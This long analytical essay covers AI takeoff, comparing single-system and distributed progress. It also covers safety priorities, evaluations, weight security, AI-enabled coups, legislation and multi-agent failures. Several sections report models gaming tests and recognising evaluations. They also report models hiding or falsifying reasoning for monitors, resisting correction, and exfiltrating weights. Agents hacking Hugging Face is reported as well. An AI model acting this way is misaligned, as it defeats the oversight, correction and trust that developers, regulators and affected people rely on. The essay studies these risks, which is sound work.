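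Hanson replied that most progress consists of small improvements that many people make and everyone else buys or copies. He imagined a company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund tools for building better tools, with the aim of eventually outgrowing the rest of the world economy. He argued that investors should be sceptical, because no company can improve everything it needs faster than everyone else combined. He also cited Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which set out in the 1960s to use computers to get better at improving computers. It invented the mouse and pioneered much of how people now work on screens, but other organisations adopted these ideas and the laboratory never pulled ahead of them.

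Hanson thought the AI systems of the time learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He argued that a project would need a lot of content, such as facts and skills, and that projects that shared content would beat one that made everything itself. He expected machine intelligence to make the whole economy grow much faster, but doubted that one project would capture most of the growth.

Language models partly support both views. They need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson said, but a single general training method can absorb it, and most of it comes from human writing rather than from trade between AI projects.

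### How many ideas drive algorithmic progress?

Researchers can now test part of the dispute by measuring algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power a method needs to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Genewein and colleagues attribute such gains largely to many incremental changes, which is what Hanson would have predicted.

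Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a total efficiency gain of about 76 times, far short of 22,000. They trained small models with and without common improvements and compared how much computing power each needed. Most improvements made a model less than twice as efficient, and all the tested changes together, including a new network design, made it 7.9 times as efficient. The rest of the total comes from published estimates for better data and other untested changes.

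Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and it replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments, the benefit of the Transformer grew with the size of the model. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern Transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. A change in how developers divide computing power between larger models and more training data also helps more at large scale. OpenAI's 2020 rule for this division put too much into size, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla.

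The table shows Gundlach and colleagues' calculations for 2023 computing budgets. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
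| All changes together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The calculation extends trends from models with fewer than 30 million weights to models thousands of times larger, so a small error in the trend would change the totals a lot. Ho and colleagues had concluded from historical data that changes of this kind, whose benefit grows with scale, were negligible. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than their estimate, and many small improvements, especially in data, could account for the difference. The analysis ends in 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models.

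If this result is roughly right, Yudkowsky was correct that a few ideas can matter far more than the rest. But Google and DeepMind published the ones they found, and competitors adopted them, which is how Hanson expected progress to spread. The result also makes it less likely that a small team in a basement would get ahead. A method that pays off only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a team with few chips could discover something as important as the Transformer and not recognize it.

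### When does self-improvement accelerate?

I. J. Good assumed that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that this may not happen even if AI does all the research, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. They start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In suitable units, it is:

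Growth rate of A = A^(−b) × L^p

A is AI's research ability and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.5, quadrupling A halves the growth that the same labour produces. The exponent *p* measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If *p* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed, but if *p* is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

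While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, better AI is equivalent to more labour. Suppose L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then:

A^(−b) × A^p = A^(p − b)

Growth accelerates if *p* is greater than *b*, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if *p* is smaller. The table's assumptions are that *b* is 0.5 and that A first doubles in 12 months.

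| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | A^(−0.1) | A^0.2 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 12.9 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 15.8 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 22.4 months | 3.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 13.9 years | 5.8 years |

With *p* at 0.7, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so any number of later doublings would fit into the first 7.7 years. Taken literally, this means ability would then be infinite. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually slows long before that point and follows an S-shaped curve. With *p* at 0.4, AI keeps improving indefinitely, but no faster than it would with a steadily growing human workforce.

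Whether a single project can achieve runaway growth therefore depends partly on how well many agents work together. Toby Ord estimates that N agents match one agent using N^0.5 to N^0.7 times as many tokens. This estimate doesn't measure *p* for AI research, but if *p* were in that range and *b* were 0.5, growth would be steady at *p* = 0.5 and accelerate at *p* = 0.7.

A high *p* also means that a project loses more speed by working alone. Suppose a project has a tenth of the world's AI research labour and shares nothing. If *p* is 0.4, it advances at 0.1^0.4, or about 40 percent, of the speed it would reach if everyone pooled their results. If *p* is 0.7, it advances at only about 20 percent of that speed. Sharing therefore helps most under the same conditions that favour runaway growth. A secretive project could still win if it did most of the world's research itself, or if its rivals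 were equally secretive.

### How close are the exponents?

Past growth gives an estimate of the ratio *p*/*b*. When A grows at a steady rate, the two terms in the model must cancel out, so *p* times the growth rate of L equals *b* times the growth rate of A. This makes *p*/*b* the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. Cunningham and colleagues measure A by algorithmic efficiency and count both people and computing power for experiments in L. A and L both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1, which is the border between slowing down and accelerating.

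Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought also put it near the border in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their median was 1.2, and their range of 0.4 to 3.6 included both progress fizzling out and an intelligence explosion. They guessed there was about a 60 percent chance that AI, after fully automating AI research, would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on uncertain inputs.

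AI research needs computing power as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. If the number of agents grows much faster than the supply of chips, the agents will have to wait to test their ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research in a 2025 study, but their results were inconclusive.

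AI may speed up only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that process needed no computing power, the total would still be 50. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

The dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found could impose a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case, in which capability is training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation, that developers found methods suited to large budgets because they expected to have them. If the supply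 of chips were fixed, developers might look for different methods and find them.

### What can agents do in AI research today?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Results varied greatly by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

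Even large gains on individual tasks can have a limited effect on the overall pace of research. If agents instantly did 46 of every 100 hours of research, people would still need 54 hours for the rest, so the work would go at most 1.9 times as fast. In practice, researchers also have to assign tasks and check the results. The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, more than half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but researchers also had more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much agents contributed.

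A shortage of computing power matters less if agents choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research problems. Each AI model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, to separate a model's judgement from its programming skill. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared each model with the best expert attempt.

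Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' results with 2.3 times less computing power (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the best results that models reached by the end of their budgets continued to double about every 14.6 months. Models may therefore be getting much quicker at producing results they could already achieve, while their best results improve at the old pace.

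TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, although choosing problems is part of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Human researchers matched those preferences about 77 percent of the time. The test treats human opinion as correct, so it would penalise a model with better judgement than the researchers, but that is unlikely to explain a score so close to chance.

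### Is the loop strong enough?

To find out whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. The strength of the loop is:

(p/b) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms)

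The ratio *p*/*b* is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, which means making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Above that threshold, growth would accelerate even without more staff or chips.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. This gives a loop strength of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

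Ramez Naam makes a stronger sceptical argument. He doubts that adding more agents will lead to repeated breakthroughs. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concludes that the loop of AI improving AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the current pace of progress already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain it.

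The productivity figure could explain much of the difference between the two estimates. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using those figures instead of four gives a loop strength of 0.14 to 0.28, so the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Self-reports are unreliable both at companies and in surveys, so both ranges are uncertain.

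Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but newer evidence contradicts this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

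The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to tests than competitors' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

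A faster pace does not prove that the loop can sustain itself. Let *k* be the strength of the loop. If growth in staff and chips alone would produce one unit of progress, feedback adds *k* units, those add *k*², and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total settles at:

1 / (1 − k)

A loop strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace of progress, which then holds steady. If feedback explained all of METR's central estimate of 1.4 times, *k* would be about 0.3. Naam's estimate implies a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 percent. METR's estimate suggests a stronger loop than Naam's, but still below the threshold. These comparisons are rough because AI research has probably not settled into a steady pace.

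The loop may also strengthen quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. An early warning is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

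### Does a lead last?

An accelerating project gains a decisive strategic advantage only if its rivals can't keep up. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that this depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between competitors, which he put at a few months to a few years. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in a week, the leader would probably finish before anyone else started. If the takeoff lasted ten years, several projects would go through it at the same time.

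Suppose, in the feedback model, that a rival works separately and reaches every level of ability six months after the leader. When the leader has doubled its ability once, it is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, whatever the value of *p*. After ten doublings, the ratio grows to 3.2 if *p* is 0.7 but shrinks to 1.2 if *p* is 0.4. The rival is still six months behind in both cases, but the same delay leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Even a 3.2-fold lead might not be decisive, because a rival with three times as many chips could run more agents to compensate.

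Rivals also learn from one another. Employees change jobs, companies publish research, and some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the best models with open weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A company can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, though the copy may do well on common tests but worse on unusual problems.

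Falling prices also spread older capabilities. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score falls by a factor of five to thirteen each year. If the underlying cost fell only fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They expect many interchangeable suppliers to offer whatever today's AI can do. In competition or conflict, though, a defender may need the latest model when an attacker has it.

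Copying works less well if the leader keeps its methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how cheaper AI systems catch up with the frontier when better hardware and methods benefit every developer. It acknowledges that proprietary data and secret methods could slow this considerably, but that cheaper systems would still catch up eventually if some progress was shared. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would be useful to others, since it told METR that its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

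A strong model is especially hard to catch up with if the company that built it keeps it internal. Outsiders can't distil the model because they never see its answers, while the company can use it to build the next one. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran on an unreleased model. Comparing only public models may therefore understate the leader's advantage, or could overstate it if a rival has an equally good unreleased model.

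Chips are harder to copy than ideas. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones, because even a company that fully understands the Transformer gets little of its 352-fold advantage without a large computing budget. Money can widen the gap. In the broader version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Investors can start the same process by funding a company they expect to win. But a rival with enough money can also buy chips, so this process widens the gap between large and small projects more than the gaps among large ones.

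A lead in AI research might not be a lead in everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. A project could improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results, but slowly at medicine or diplomacy. It could also discover a method that helps models learn quickly from little data, which would turn a narrow lead into a broad one. Even a narrow lead could be enough to override others if it included the ability to break into their computers.

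### Which picture fits the data?

On the single-system view, a few secret insights will drive progress, and the leader's advantage will grow as AI takes over its research. On the distributed view, improvements will come from many sources and be copied quickly, and the lead will stay small or change hands. The evidence on each point is mixed.

| | Supports the single-system picture | Supports the distributed picture |
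|---|---|---|
| Sources of progress | Two changes account for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed | Different companies found them, and data and later methods may have added many smaller gains |
| Access to progress | The largest developers benefit most, and now keep more secret | Published methods, open weights and distillation help others follow |
| AI's effect on research | METR thinks AI has sped up Anthropic's progress | OpenAI also reports rapid gains, so more than one company is speeding up |
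| Size of the lead | Unreleased models may hide a large one | Public models with open weights trailed by only months in 2025 |

These results fit a small number of very large projects, each running many instances and able to learn from what the others reveal, better than they fit either picture in its pure form. Contrary to the UberTool argument, a project can stay in the race without most of the world's tools or knowledge, because general models do work that would once have taken many specialised tools. But a small team cannot turn one clever idea into a decisive advantage if showing the idea's value takes a billion dollars of chips.

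One project could still end up ahead in such an industry. If each company kept its best model and methods to itself, rivals would have less to copy, and a lead of a few months would matter more as research sped up. If the loop strength were below 1, research could speed up only so far without more people and chips. If it rose above 1 at one company first, that company could extend its lead during the time its rivals usually take to catch up.

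## What should safety work concentrate on if one system pulls ahead?

If AI research speeds itself up at one company first, people may have only a limited time to correct that company's system. Early on, the developer can retrain the model or switch it off, a regulator can intervene, and customers can move to a rival. But if the system becomes able to stop its developer from changing it, or the developer becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else, the system's goals and the developer's decisions would be very hard to reverse. If one system pulls ahead, safety work should therefore concentrate on the values of the leading model and the conduct of the company that trains it, while both can still change.

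### The one-attempt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave the best-known version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and training does not reliably produce the goals they intend.
2. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would resist correction, and would succeed.
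3. Developers can test their alignment methods only on systems too weak to succeed, and a method that works on those may fail on a stronger one.
4. Failure with the stronger system would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it and try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity has one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. They think current methods are so far from adequate that governments should agree to stop anyone from building one.

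They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair in flight. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program gave its results in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds, an error someone could have fixed in minutes on the ground.

Losing the chance to retry greatly lowers the chance of success, even when each method is fairly promising. Suppose each new alignment method has a 30 percent chance of working. If developers can recognise failures and recover from them, the chance that at least one of ten methods works is about 97 percent (1 − 0.7^10), compared with 30 percent for a single attempt.

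### How sharp is the line?

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that tests on weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones. Developers release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can use each one to help examine the next. If capabilities grow in small steps, as Paul Christiano expects, the first model that could escape human control will closely resemble earlier ones that could not, and developers will have a lot of relevant experience by the time they build it.

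Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a small change in ability may greatly change what a model has reason to do. Suppose 20 successive models have all accepted correction. Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky used in his reply to Chollet, gives the next model a 21/22 chance (about 95 percent) of accepting it too. But the rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones. A model with the wrong goals has good reason to behave well while resistance is hopeless, but loses that reason once it could win. This reply is convincing only for models that have goals extending beyond their current task and can plan around them. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers can study whether training produces such models.

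The claim about training is also open to dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection. Natural selection gave people a taste for high-energy food, but people then invented sweeteners with no calories. Developers have much more control than natural selection did, since they choose the training data, look for bad results and train again. But their control is far from complete, because models do learn to get high scores by cheating.

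The argument also assumes that no one could stop the system once it tried to resist. That depends on whether its lead is large enough for it to overcome its developer, governments and rival AI systems. If the lead is small, people could still be able to respond after a failure, even a terrible one. There is therefore a stronger case for preventing the first failure than for believing that everything depends on one attempt.

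### What a passed test is worth

Work on the individual model tries to give it acceptable goals and to find out whether the attempt succeeded. A good test is one that a dangerous model would fail. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals, that a safe model always passes a test, and that a dangerous one passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

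0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8)

If *q* is 0.1, passing the test lowers the chance from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If the model can usually recognise tests and *q* is 0.9, the chance falls only to about 18 percent. Repeating the test a hundred times would not help much if the model recognises it every time.

There is evidence that *q* is rising. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. Researchers also used to rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites sources who say the most advanced internal models sometimes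 hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

### Why testing before release is too late

Companies traditionally test a model most thoroughly just before they release it, but by then they may have used it for months to write code and do research. An internal agent may have access to the systems that train and monitor its successors, so it could do damage that a customer's chatbot could not. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic (2026) considers a misaligned model less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through Anthropic's own internal use. Anthropic had not released its most capable model when the period covered by that report ended in July.

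Internal models have already caused harm outside the companies that built them. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible, so a test just before public release would have come too late to prevent the hack.

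One alternative is to assess the whole company regularly, including its internal models, its monitoring and its staff's use of AI. METR (2026) tried this and found it much more promising for assessing misalignment than testing one model at release. Companies can also act on tests during development. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, after internal tests found that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By early September OpenAI was using Astra to check the Navier–Stokes proof, so the pause did not keep the model out of use for long.

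### METR's reasons for thinking the risk was low

Anthropic's report argues in unusual detail that a real set of models is safe enough to use. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause great harm, and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If that last claim is wrong, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

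Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

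A year earlier, METR had also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities when it agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Limited capability is a good reason to think today's model is safe, but it stops applying as models improve. If one system pulls far ahead, this reason will fail first, and the case for safety will have to rest on the alignment training and safeguards that METR trusted less.

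The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR saw much more evidence for its later assessment of Anthropic's research, but had to publish the assessment with heavy redactions. Outsiders therefore still have to accept a good deal that they can't check.

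### Doubts inside the companies

Mills's November article for Axios draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They say many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to deceive them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about the gap between weak and strong systems, but it comes from someone who works with the models.

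The sources are anonymous and may be more worried than their colleagues, and Mills does not say what share of employees holds each view. But the article and METR's review both suggest that the companies' models are improving faster than the evidence that they are safe.

Some employees suggest keeping the strongest models for internal use. That would keep the models away from criminals and careless customers, but it would not remove the dangers of the company's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

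### Protecting the weights

A developer's precautions are worth little if someone can steal its model. A thief who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards with further training and run as many copies as their chips allow. The original developer can't update those copies or switch them off. A misaligned model might also try to copy its own weights to computers outside the company, where the developer couldn't control the copies either.

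Because a model's weights are large files, a developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave its computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit can't be lower than the traffic that customers need, and it doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. Companies therefore also restrict who can reach the files and monitor what those people do. None of this protects against a rival that learns to train an equally capable model itself.

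### What the developer's leaders could do

Even if the weights are secure and the model is obedient, the people in charge could cause a disaster by using it to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines this danger. Anyone who wants to take over a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and their refusal has stopped many attempts. Advanced AI could do their work and would not refuse unless someone had trained it to.

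Davidson and colleagues identify three sources of risk. Leaders could replace people loyal to the law, for example in the armed forces, with AI that is openly loyal to the leaders themselves. A developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which might pass to later models it helps train and spread to every institution that uses them. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to a model that is far better than any other at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

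Ordinary alignment research does not remove these dangers and could increase them, because if alignment means doing what the developer wants, a perfectly aligned model would help its developer carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and having outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. They also want companies to record and review how their staff use the strongest models, and to give several institutions access to the same capabilities so that nobody has them alone.

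These measures conflict with other priorities. Someone could steal the model from any outside institution that has access to it, and a model that refuses its developer's instructions may be harder to correct if its values are wrong. A partial solution is to let the developer retrain the model only when several people approve, while the model refuses to help any individual seize power. The plan to keep the strongest models internal reduces misuse by outsiders, but it also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

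Companies can change their promises to restrain themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected, among other complaints, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, even if others did not, when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Calvin also objected that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains nothing binding about internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needs flexibility and has often made sacrifices for safety.

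Companies have good reason to keep their safety limits flexible, since one that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But every company in the race can reason the same way, and Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, argues that competition pushes all of them to underinvest in safety. If companies can set aside a limit whenever it makes competing harder, the limit will not hold when one of them is about to gain a decisive advantage.

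### Laws that approve or block a model

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which has passed, would replace some of this discretion with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
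| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Requires testing before internal use as well as release, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The proposals closely fit the single-system picture because they locate the danger in a particular model, hold its developer responsible and let officials intervene before the model is in use. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because it would also let the regulator prevent a company from fully automating AI research by requiring human oversight. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had urged Senate leaders to require more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them.

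Another bill would require a way to turn dangerous systems off. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order would help while the company controls every copy and the model can't interfere, but it would do nothing about stolen weights or a system that had already escaped.

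Timing is a problem for any law that relies on acting early. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Anthropic's models kept improving 1.9 times as fast as before, METR's central estimate, those 18 months would bring as much progress as 34 months used to.

### Is this the wrong target?

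Evans and colleagues object that fear of a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They want policymakers to concentrate on the institutions in which people and AI agents will work together. They also argue that training a model on people's feedback resembles a parent correcting a child and can't scale to a society of billions of agents.

The objection somewhat weakens the one-attempt argument, which depends on a system that does not yet exist, but it is much weaker against testing models before use. A few developers already train the models that most agents run on, and a flaw in one of those models can affect every agent that uses it. Lawmakers have written their bills with these companies in mind. Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, said it focused on "the handful of companies" at the frontier (Ripon Advance,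 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The hack of Hugging Face also shows that an internal model can be dangerous long before it becomes superintelligent.

Evans and colleagues are right that approving each model separately would not reveal what happens when millions of agents interact, so markets and networks need safeguards. They also argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. If only a company's own staff can examine its strongest model, the company is such a concentration, and this principle supports outside testing of that model.

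## What should safety work concentrate on if general AI is spread across many systems?

If general capability is spread across many agents, dangers that arise only when they interact could matter as much as a flaw in any one model. Safety work would then have to cover both the agents and the rules for how they trade, communicate and check one another.

### Safe agents, harmful result

Suppose ten hospitals each use 100 doses of an antibiotic a week and keep little in reserve. One supplier ships 1,000 doses a week, enough for all ten. Each hospital's purchasing agent orders two extra weeks' supply if the supplier warns of a possible shortage. When one agent is tested alone, this rule protects its hospital. Then the supplier sends a warning, and all ten agents order 300 doses. The supplier still has its usual 1,000 doses that week, but it fills orders as they arrive, so the first three hospitals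 get 300 doses each, the fourth gets 100 and the other six get none.

No agent malfunctioned or disobeyed its hospital. Making each agent more protective of its own hospital would worsen the shortage, because each would order more or sooner. A test would reveal the problem only if it put several agents in one market with a limited supply. Human buyers hoard too, but agents can act within seconds, and ten agents running on the same model are likely to react the same way at the same time.

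*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices by tracking each other. If one program always charges 99 percent of its rival's price and the other charges 125 percent, each round of updates multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $40 book passes $20 million after 62 rounds. In 2011 the real programs raised the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93. Either program would have looked reasonable in a test against a fixed price.

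A group can also have a preference that none of its members shows. In an experiment that Baronchelli helped run, agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The groups settled on shared names, and a group could come to strongly prefer one name even when no individual agent did. Groups can also differ from their members in ability. In 2026, OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face's systems, and roughly 700 of them together pursued goals that none could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

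### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict is when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is when agents cooperate where people want competition, as between rival shops.

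To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, repeatedly leaving no clear path for the emergency vehicle, while models without this training failed in only two. Because the researchers gave the models incompatible habits, the experiment shows how much harm such a mismatch can do, but not how often one would arise. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when agents have no time to communicate.

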